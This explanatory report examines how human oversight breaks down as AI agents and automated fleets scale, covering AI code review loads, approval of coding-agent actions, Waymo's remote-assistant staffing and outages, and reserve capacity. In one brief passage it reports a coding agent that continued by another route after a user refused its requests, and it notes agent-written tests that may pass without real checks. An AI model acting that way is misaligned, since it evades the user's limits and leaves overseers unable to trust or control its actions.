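Warnings about particular cases may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians took a similar test with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The light relies on other AI models for part of the checking, so a green light could make physicians more likely to accept an error that all three models missed.

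### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a real case much like the invented one. In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the main program. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

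Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

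The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment as before. These silent approvals accounted for nearly all of the extra review load.

If review caught fewer faults, reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) should become more common. In the invented example, the share of changes that were faulty and passed review rose from 1 percent to 2.5 percent. At the real company, however, reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. These results are evidence against the simple view that hurried review ruins quality. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the agents' code may have had fewer faults to begin with.

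But He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality. A change is reverted only if someone notices the fault, and a design that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI help closed without explicit review. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than those written by people. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that human review comments per line of code fell in leading AI projects as output grew. These findings can all be true, because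 a long change may attract more comments in total but fewer per line, and because the projects and kinds of change differ.

### Approving an agent's actions

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) presents Anthropic's own analysis of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

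Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since users who had stopped paying attention would not interrupt more. But an interruption shows only that the user noticed something. In Anthropic's sample, 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which is easy to notice. Nobody knows how many harmful actions ran without an interruption.

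When users approve each step, they approve nearly all of them. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic figure of 93 percent. This doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 93 percent if the other 7 percent were the only bad requests. Incident reports are more informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but the file may contain any instructions.

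*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to approve a whole plan instead of each step. This reduces the number of approval requests, but the agent may depart from the plan or do more than the user asked. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a user described refusing several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The user could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit.

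Another remedy is to require human approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public service appear irreversible, although its own AI made the classification. If the same share applied to the 6,000 requests in the earlier example, only 48 would need approval. A person could spend a minute on each, enough to find out what the action does, and finish in 48 minutes instead of eight hours.

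Software then has to sort the requests, and it will sometimes make mistakes. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, thinks Claude Code's automatic screening is better than asking people for constant approval, but says it would still have allowed the action in 11 percent of the cases he discusses. A backup of the database is useful whether people or software approve the requests.

### The work people kept

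As agents take on longer tasks, the people who use them spend less time writing code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for each day of work by the company's researchers. If checking an hour of an agent's work took 15 minutes, checking everything would take a researcher 6.2 hours of an eight-hour day.

People still steered the agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also reports that people set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided when to scale up or pause. The figures are self-reported, and an AI classifier judged whether the tasks had succeeded. They also don't show whether the interventions were necessary, since some people may have stepped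 in only to save time.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, outside researchers Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents work without human guidance. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference.

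The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Each agent had dropped its most ambitious idea within ten hours because of small, weak tests, and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders. But these reviewers listed fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. People still had to decide which faults mattered, even when a machine could find them. This is a reason to be cautious about the automated reviews at He and colleagues' company.

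The test covered only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred approach to each question. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

More recent figures suggest that people are also letting AI direct more of their work. Bodkin and colleagues report that in August 2026, Anthropic rated 26 percent of its own research and development work as led by Claude. "Led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. This figure is also self-reported. The person mostly reviews the work, and the definition does not require them to understand the result.

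### Signs that approval has become a formality

A company can look for warning signs in its records, but each has a possible innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviewers approve changes faster than they could read them | They discussed the changes beforehand |
| Approvals rise while comments stay level | The changes have become simpler or better |
| Users approve nearly every request | Nearly every request is harmless |
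| Reviewers rely on passing tests as proof that the code is right | The tests cover everything the code has to do |

The last sign is easy to miss because tests look like independent evidence. If the agent that wrote the shop's checkout code also wrote its tests, the tests could all pass without checking a price at noon on a sale day.

A company can measure how many faults its reviewers catch by planting known ones. If it hides 20 among a month's code changes and reviewers catch 8, the estimated catch rate is 40 percent, though with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 20 and 65 percent. Someone must keep a list of the planted faults and remove any that get through before customers use the code. The company should tell reviewers about the practice and use the results to set workloads rather than to punish people. Otherwise, reviewers will look for planted faults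 instead of real ones.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding instead. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the team responsible to explain it without AI. The team must know the design and the code's behaviour thoroughly but need not explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. If the team fails, work that depends on the piece stops until someone understands it.

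They argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. This goes slightly too far, because a person who doesn't understand a command can still refuse it for touching the customer database, though that person could not have found the pricing fault. The audits are only a proposal, so nobody knows how much time they would take or how many faults they would prevent. The proposal has some support from a 1996 experiment, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

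Accountability helps only if reviewers have time to check. The company in the example needs 50 hours of careful review a day and has 25. Asking its reviewers to sign for every change would make them responsible for faults they have no time to find. Unless the company hires more reviewers or produces less, its managers should decide which changes go out without careful review, and answer for the faults in them.

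## Working out how many people are needed

A company can plan its code reviewers from daily totals because a code change can usually wait until tomorrow. For robotaxis, daily totals underestimate how many remote assistants are needed, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can't wait that long. The invented service with 100 cars gets 300 one-minute requests a day, so if it runs for 20 hours a day, one assistant is busy a quarter of the time. But when a concert ends and ten cars need help at once, the last of them waits nine minutes.

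To find out how many people should be on duty, a designer needs four estimates:

- how often each machine needs help
- how long the help takes, including the time to understand the situation
- how long the machine can wait
- whether many machines are likely to need help at once

Suppose a car outside the concert can wait two minutes before it causes a jam. Three assistants would start on nine of the ten requests in that time, but the tenth car would wait three minutes. The service therefore needs four people that evening, although one seemed plenty based on the daily total.

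If a machine cannot wait for help at all, no number of people is enough. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that a humanoid robot has to keep its balance even when its connection fails, so it must do this without outside help.

These estimates give the number of people on duty, not the number of employees. Covering one post day and night takes 168 hours a week. If each employee works 35 of them, one post needs 4.8 employees.

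### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can serve in turn:

fan-out = (time a machine runs unaided ÷ time per interaction) + 1

Suppose a delivery robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. While it runs, the person can help nine other robots for a minute each. Adding the first robot gives a fan-out of 9/1 + 1 = 10.

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that each robot needs help just as the person becomes free and that the person never gets a break.

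The interaction time has to include the time the person spends finding out what is going on. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, cites an experiment in which switching between tasks slowed people's responses by several seconds. If the person needs 15 seconds to work out where the robot is and why it stopped, each interaction takes 75 seconds, and the fan-out drops from ten to about eight.

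### Experiments on supervising many machines

The review by Chen and colleagues also covers simulator experiments that looked for the point at which one person has too many machines.

| Study | What one person supervised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Guerlain, 2007 | Missiles in flight, while answering messages | Performance fell above 16 missiles |
| Earlier studies of air traffic control | Aircraft | Controllers could handle up to 17 well |
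| Ruff and colleagues, 2002 | One, two or four drones | People knew less about the situation as the number rose, especially when flying by hand |
| Cummings and Mitchell, 2006 | Four drones, with frequent changes of plan | People did worst when the software asked for their consent to its proposals |

The estimates of 16 missiles and four drones are for different jobs. A missile flies to its target by itself and needs only an occasional new order, while the drones in the last experiment kept needing new plans. A fan-out of 16 means that a machine runs unaided for 15 times as long as each interaction takes, and a machine that needs constant replanning runs unaided for far less time than that. A designer should therefore measure both times for the machine in question rather than use a number from another job.

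The quality of people's decisions can also drop while they still seem to be keeping up. Under time pressure, the participants redirecting missiles often chose one that was good enough instead of the best one. Answering one machine's request can also make a supervisor miss something about another. In another experiment, people watched video from a drone and a ground robot and had to report when a target's icon moved on their map. They missed most of the moves, especially when the ground robot stopped and its status bar flashed.

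More automation does not necessarily raise the limit. In the 2002 study, people who had to approve a decision aid's proposals spent extra time checking them when the aid was right 95 percent of the time, which lengthens each interaction. In the 2006 study, people using software that acted unless they objected understood the current situation better but destroyed more targets by mistake.

### Utilisation and waiting

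Utilisation is the share of available working time that demand takes up:

utilisation = (requests per minute × minutes per request) ÷ people on duty

Waits rise steeply as utilisation nears 100 percent. Requests arrive unevenly, and a person with some slack catches up after each cluster. Someone who is busy 99 percent of the time has hardly any slack, so each cluster adds to the delay left by the last one. For one person, with requests that arrive independently and answers that vary widely in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives

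average wait = average time per answer × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

At 50 percent utilisation, the average wait is as long as one answer takes, and at 90 percent it is nine times as long. The table compares one person with 70 people who share a single queue, assuming each answer takes 30 seconds.

| Utilisation | Average wait with one person | Average wait with 70 people |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 75 seconds | almost none |
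| 90% | 4.5 minutes | about 1 second |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | about 5 seconds |
| 99% | 50 minutes | about 39 seconds |

A large team can work much closer to its limit because someone is nearly always about to finish. At 71 percent utilisation, fewer than one request in 200 has to wait. But the table assumes that machines need help independently of each other. When one event leaves hundreds of them needing help at once, utilisation can exceed 100 percent, and the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. A manager could easily conclude from the table that the team is too big, when it may need the spare capacity for such surges.

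### Waymo's 70 assistants

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for more than 3,000 vehicles in six American cities, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per assistant. Waymo does not publish how often its vehicles send requests for help, so the request rates below are assumptions.

If each vehicle sends two requests an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the fleet sends 100 requests a minute. This keeps 50 people busy, so utilisation is 71 percent. Fan-out gives the same result. Each vehicle runs unaided for 29.5 minutes between half-minute answers, so one person could serve at most 60 vehicles. The fleet's 43 vehicles per person is 71 percent of that limit.

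If requests double to 200 a minute, 70 people can still answer only 140. After 20 minutes, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one waits nearly nine minutes. If requests then return to 100 a minute, the team can answer 40 more than arrive each minute, so clearing the queue takes another 30 minutes and the delays last 50 minutes in total.

This is probably too pessimistic, because a vehicle that has stopped to wait may not send new requests. If so, the queue stops growing once about 900 vehicles are standing still. The other 2,100 then send 140 requests a minute, which is as many as the team can answer, and the wait levels off at about six minutes. But this happens only because nearly a third of the fleet has stopped, and stopped vehicles may block others that then need help too.

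The real request rates might completely change the estimate of how many people are needed. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their assistants intervene, because the rates would show how autonomous the cars are, but all seven refused to answer. Waymo's staffing still puts a limit on how much help its fleet can normally need. Seventy people can give 3,000 vehicles an average of 84 seconds of help per vehicle-hour, and if the fleet normally needed that much or more, the queue would never clear. A regulator checking the staffing would also need to know how long the answers take and the request rate on the worst day.

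### Where the assistants are and how long signals take

Of the seven companies, only Waymo uses assistants abroad. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence, not an American one. The half in the United States includes an emergency team that deals with collisions, the police and towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Only this team has the special training, so not all 70 assistants can take every kind of request.

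Markey's office also asked how long a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and assistant. A dash means its report gives no figure.

| Company | Average delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | – |
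| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no study has found the corresponding limit for advice. The difference between driving and advising matters most for Tesla, which told the office that its assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Remote driving also takes more staff time than advice. Moving a car 300 metres at top speed takes 67 seconds, more than twice the time assumed for an answer, and the assistant can do nothing else while driving.

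For a company whose assistants only give advice, the average signal delay has little effect on staffing. Even from the Philippines, a signal's round trip takes only half a second, about a thousandth of the nine-minute wait in the worked example. A shortage of assistants can therefore delay an answer far more than distance does. Markey's office is still right to ask for worst-case delays, since an assistant may answer from an outdated picture.

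### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before they go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already full.

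Waymo told the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped 1,593 times, an average of nearly twice each, according to company data cited by The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo had at first refused to disclose this number, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company for refusing. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a figure of 63 reported cases, but it includes only cars that stopped in intersections.

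The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the mayor's text messages from that evening, and Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) carries its account. At 4 p.m., Waymo's press office said the cars were still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the company's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. and had the cars park or return to their depots. At 8:24 p.m., the chief executive told Lurie all the locations he had reported were clear.

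At least three vehicles got in the way of emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that they delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo also took longer to answer its hotline for police and firefighters because of the surge. City officials had trouble getting through, and Waymo later apologised.

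Waymo's explanation is plausible, but it depends on how closely the requests came together. Suppose every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer. Those answers would have kept only five or six people busy if spread over 11 hours, but 29 if concentrated in two. Waymo then had about 2,500 vehicles, whose ordinary requests would have occupied another 42 people at the assumed rate. The two-hour case would therefore have needed 71 people, just above the 70 on duty. The daily total alone can't explain the backlog unless the requests were bunched, the answers took much longer than usual, or something else went wrong.

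One possible cause is the phone network. CBS News reports that mobile service failed and that the cars lost contact with the company. If so, more assistants would not have helped. Another is poor handling of the queue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an early comment on the outage, law professor Smith speculated that bad systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of people alone. He had noticed a similar weakness elsewhere in the industry. All these causes could have been at work on different streets.

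Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. The worked example supports his view. In it, 900 vehicles stopped wherever they needed help and waited in the queue. If the company had parked at least that many early on, its assistants could have handled the remaining requests, and it could have chosen where the cars stood.

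Waymo's main change was to send its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This seems a better remedy than hiring, because it removes the reason many cars asked for help at once, though the cars must now judge correctly what a person used to confirm. The company also promised better emergency plans. It later told a city hearing that it had increased its "surge-staffing", according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), but gave no numbers. Mary Cummings, the critic of levels of automation, wants federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports.

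Some of the work fell to people Waymo does not employ. According to Futurism, the head of the city's emergency department complained at the hearing that police and firefighters were becoming a "default roadside assistance" for the cars.

### The jams of July 2026

Dozens of Waymo cars became stuck in traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). This was a different kind of shortage, because a remote assistant can tell a car which way to go but cannot recharge it.

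Each kind of residual work therefore needs its own calculation. Suppose 12 cars have flat batteries, the company has three tow crews, and each tow takes an hour and a half. The crews remove the last car after six hours. If they also have to get through the jam and each tow takes three hours, they finish after 12 hours. Doubling the crews would only bring the time back to six hours, because the event that creates the requests also makes each one slower to deal with.

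The jam had causes other than Waymo. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed (*Take me Waymo, I’m home*). Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, points out that more visitors came than expected, many in their own cars. Uber's letter blaming Waymo deserves some caution because the two companies compete.

Lurie then asked California for tougher rules on robotaxis during major events and emergencies. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* describes a federal bill he also backed, which would hold companies accountable for their emergency hotlines and for training first responders. A duty to answer the hotline would help only if it also applied during surges like the one in December, when the hotline slowed down.

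State regulators said soon after the power cut that they were looking into it, but do not appear to have published a finding on its cause. In August 2026, one of the regulators approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). The state's later order to keep the cars off freeways concerned construction zones, not staffing.

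### Which request to answer first

Once a queue has formed, its order can matter as much as the number of people answering requests. Suppose one assistant has five requests. Four are from parked cars. Each takes 30 seconds to answer and does 1 unit of harm per minute until it is resolved. The fifth is from a car outside a fire station. It takes two minutes to answer and does 20 units of harm per minute until it is resolved. If the assistant answers the parked cars first, the total harm is 85 units. If the assistant answers the car outside the fire station first, it is 53.

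The better order comes from scoring each request by its harm per minute of delay divided by the minutes of help it needs, then answering the highest score first. The car at the fire station scores 10 and each parked car scores 2, so the request from the fire station comes first. Answering the quickest requests first would have led to the worse order.

The rule treats each vehicle separately, which may not work in a jam. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in the power cut were blocking others. If a car has five others stuck behind it, its score should include the harm done by all six.

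Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, tested ways of ranking 100 simulated robots for human help, which the robots also learn from. Their method puts stuck robots first, then those where the software's choice of action is uncertain, then those likely to get stuck soon. It scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives on how well the robots did their tasks relative to the human time spent on them.

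That is the best case, and it comes from walking robots and robot hands rather than traffic. The method also leaves stuck robots idle at first, because people's time is better spent teaching the others, and this would be unacceptable on a public road. The experiment is good evidence that the order in which robots get help can make a large difference, but a robotaxi company would need to base that order on harm to other people.

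Machines can also avoid wasting people's time. Supervisors sometimes step in because a robot seems about to hit something, although it would have turned in time. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee et al., 2018) used a supervisor's past interventions to estimate when that person starts to worry, and made the robots avoid obstacles before that point. In the user study, needless interventions fell by a statistically significant amount. If a supervisor steps in 60 times an hour and 20 of these interventions are needless, avoiding half of the needless ones would free a sixth of the time spent on interventions, assuming they all take equally long.

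## Keeping capacity in reserve

A company that frees a sixth of its supervisors' time can keep that time in reserve or cut a sixth of the supervisors' jobs. Cutting jobs saves money immediately, while the benefit of a reserve is visible only on days when things go wrong.

Suppose a control centre receives requests at random moments. Each takes five minutes, and together they keep six people busy on average. The queueing method used for the robotaxi assistants gives these waits:

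| People on duty | Requests that find everyone busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8 seconds |
| 9 | 20% | 20 seconds |
| 8 | 36% | 54 seconds |
| 7 | 61% | 3 minutes |

Cutting the staff on duty by 30 percent, from ten people to seven, multiplies the wait by more than 20, even though an average of four of the ten are idle at any moment. That idle time looks like waste, and a manager who cuts one post at a time may not expect such a large increase, because the first cut adds only 12 seconds to the wait.

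The cuts do more harm on an unusual day. Suppose a storm raises demand by half. With ten people, the average wait settles at a little over three minutes, about the same as with seven people on an ordinary day. Seven people can answer 84 requests an hour, but 108 now arrive, so the queue grows by 24 an hour. After two hours, a new request has to wait more than half an hour.

A reserve can still cost more than it is worth. If a post costs $40 an hour, three extra posts cost $960 per eight-hour shift. If a storm comes once in 100 shifts on average, the company spends $96,000 on the reserve for each storm, not counting the benefit of shorter waits on ordinary days. That is cheap if the delays would block fire engines, but expensive if they would only hold up parcels. The manager will find it hard to learn from experience how harmful the delays would be, because there is a 74 percent chance that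 no storm comes in the first 30 shifts after the cut.

### How reserves erode

In 1997, Rasmussen proposed an explanation for why such cuts tend to continue. He pictured work as moving within limits set by bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures push the work towards the limit of safe performance. This can happen without anyone deciding to take a risk, because each step saves money or effort and usually does no harm.

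The manager of the control centre cuts the staff from ten to seven. The operators now face a queue, so they stop comparing each reading with a second sensor and finish a request in four minutes instead of five. The cut seems to have worked because the average wait drops from three minutes to 30 seconds, but the centre has lost its protection against a faulty sensor.

Rasmussen expected safety margins to shrink wherever these pressures are strong and people cannot see the limit. He therefore wanted organisations to make the limit visible and teach people to cope near it, rather than fight every departure from procedure. He drew on accidents such as the 1987 ferry capsizing at Zeebrugge, where the people planning the cargo, the passengers and the timetable made separate decisions without seeing their combined effect. Uber cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one before the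 Tempe crash, which also fits the pattern.

These cases are weak evidence because investigators who start from an accident will usually find earlier cost cuts, and many companies cut costs without having an accident. A better test would follow many organisations and check whether those under more pressure lose their margins faster.

David Woods, who had warned about responsibility without authority, was more concerned with what happens when a system reaches its limits. A brittle system collapses suddenly when events push it past what it can handle. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, the ability to extend capacity when something unexpected happens. His theory assumes only that resources are finite and that change continues. Every person, team or machine will therefore sometimes approach saturation,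 the point where it has no capacity left, and will need others to extend its capacity.

Suppose the storm hits the centre when it has seven people. A neighbouring centre has ten people and ordinary demand, so it lends three. The average wait at each centre is then about three minutes. If the neighbour has also cut its staff to seven, lending one person leaves six people with enough work to occupy all of them full time, and its queue keeps growing. The neighbour's spare staff were a reserve for both centres, though its accounts would show only their cost. If the storm hits both centres, neither can help the other.

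Woods (2018) also argued that the ability to stretch has to exist before anyone needs it. City fire commanders keep some crews uncommitted for this reason. If they wait until they are certain they need more crews, the crews arrive too late.

The theory draws on cases such as a Taiwanese hospital that treated mass casualties after a dust explosion and a transport company during Hurricane Sandy. These cases show how people find extra capacity, but not how often that capacity saves a system from collapse. Woods called his ten rules "proto-theorems", and they still need testing. The reasoning could also become circular if researchers call a system extensible because it coped and brittle because it failed. To avoid this, they would have to rate its extensibility beforehand.

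A team's reserve capacity is hard to measure beforehand, because nobody can see exactly where the team breaks down without pushing it there. The limit also moves, as Woods explained in an interview with Increment (*Dr. David D. Woods*). It might fall when a centre replaces two experienced operators with less experienced ones, even though the number of staff stays the same. A manager can at least record the share of requests that arrive when everyone is busy, which rose from 10 to 61 percent in the example without any storm. A drill that takes two people off duty for an hour would reveal more, provided they can return at once.

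### Responses to overload

When the storm comes, the centre with seven people has to find capacity for another 24 requests an hour or prevent that many from arriving.

| Response | What it takes in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Call in staff | Three more people | They need time to arrive |
| Drop low-value work | Turning away a quarter of the requests | Someone has to know which ones matter least |
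| Slow down | Running the machines at three-quarters of their normal pace | Less output, and some processes cannot run slowly |
| Stop safely | Taking a quarter of the machines out of service | Each needs a safe place or state in which to stop |
| Give the machine more authority | Letting it settle the simplest quarter of the requests | Nobody checks those decisions |

If the extra staff take 45 minutes to arrive, 18 requests are already waiting when they start. Ten people can answer only 12 more requests an hour than arrive, so clearing the queue takes another hour and a half. Calling the extra staff 45 minutes earlier, based on a weather forecast, would avoid most of this, but the company would sometimes pay three extra people when no storm came.

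Dropping work takes effect immediately, but busy operators have little time to decide what to drop, so the centre should prepare a list in advance. Slowing or stopping some of the machines is also quick, and would probably have helped in the San Francisco power cut.

When a storm overloads the staff, it is safer to slow down and drop work until extra people arrive, and to extend the machine's authority only to decisions that people can reverse later. Giving the machine broader authority would let work continue without anyone having to travel, but the storm may also produce cases that the machine handles badly. If the machine settles 27 requests an hour and gets 2 percent of them wrong, it makes about one mistake every two hours. If its error rate rises to 20 percent, it makes more than five an hour.

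### Automation that adjusts to the operator

In adaptive automation, software estimates a person's workload, takes over a task when the estimate is too high, and returns it when the estimate falls. This lets people keep doing the task when they have time for it. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combined physiological and behavioural data to estimate the workload of people doing surveillance in a simulator, then used such estimates to trigger assistance.

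The software needs one threshold for taking over a task and a lower one for returning it. Suppose it scores an operator's workload from 0 to 100 and takes over a task whenever the score is above 70. An operator whose score hovers around 70 could lose and regain the task several times a minute. Taking the task at 80 and returning it at 60 prevents this.

The machine can also hand over a task because the person has too little to do. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while checking for failures in the automation that watched the engines. In the first 40 minutes, they missed most of those failures. The software then gave the engine task for ten minutes to everyone in one group, and only to people who had been monitoring poorly in a second group. After the automation took the task back, both groups caught significantly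 more failures.

Since the fixed schedule also worked, a designer may not need to measure the operator. The result supports Bainbridge's proposal for a short period of manual control in every shift. But the experiment ran for only 90 minutes, so it can't show whether the benefit would last through months of routine work.

The main danger of adaptive automation is that it transfers authority when the operator does not expect it. Suppose the reactor reaches 84 °C and the operator opens the cooling valve by ten percentage points. At that moment the workload score passes 80, so the controller takes over the valve and opens it by another ten. The reactor cools too far, and the operator does not know why. The operator is likely to miss such a transfer because the heavy workload that triggers it leaves little attention for noticing it.

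Returning the task to the operator can also go wrong. The score may drop because the operator has lost track of events and stopped trying, and the software would then return control of the valve to someone who is not ready. The software could require confirmation before each transfer, but this adds work at the busiest moment. A reasonable compromise is for the software to announce the change, wait until the operator has finished the current action, and let the operator cancel the transfer with one button.

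### From five people in the cockpit to two

Airlines have been reducing their cockpit crews for decades. According to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, a crew in the 1950s could include a captain, a copilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios and navigation equipment made the last two jobs unnecessary. The remaining third crew member, usually a flight engineer but sometimes a qualified pilot, watched the engines and other systems.

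By the early 1980s, manufacturers had automated much of the flight engineer's work. American pilots' unions objected to losing the third crew member, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that the new jets did not need one to be safe. Two pilots became the norm. Airliners have since become much safer, partly because of better engines, training and navigation. This record is good evidence that two pilots can be enough, but it doesn't show that the third crew member added nothing.

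The cut from three crew members to two is also a poor guide to the cut from two to one. Suppose that each crew member independently catches 90 percent of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, three people let 1 through, two let 10 through and one lets 100 through. The first cut adds 9 errors and the second adds 90. Real crew members often miss the same things, so the difference would be smaller, but losing the last colleague would still be likely to add more errors than losing the one before. That colleague is also the only person who can take over if the pilot collapses.

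### One pilot at the controls in cruise

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires two pilots at the controls on commercial flights in jets and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Airbus and Dassault applied between 2019 and 2022 for permission to let one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies, according to Travel Tomorrow. Both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest, and the proposal is meant to reduce the number needed.

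Airbus argues that new technology would let crews "better organise their presence in the cockpit". Other supporters point out that little happens in cruise, and that airlines would save wages and cope better with a shortage of pilots. The proposal also extends a practice that European rules already allow, in which one pilot naps in the seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study commissioned by EASA and led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, draws on published research, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. In the arrangement the researchers tested, one pilot was away sleeping for 150 minutes. The autopilot had to be on, and the other pilot would call the sleeping pilot back if something needed a difficult decision.

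The resting pilot is a reserve but needs time before taking over. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can impair people for up to 35 minutes, and the pilot then needs a briefing. Most participants in one experiment had trouble following a fixed recovery period, and several called it unrealistic. A captain would find it hard to sit and wait during an emergency. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

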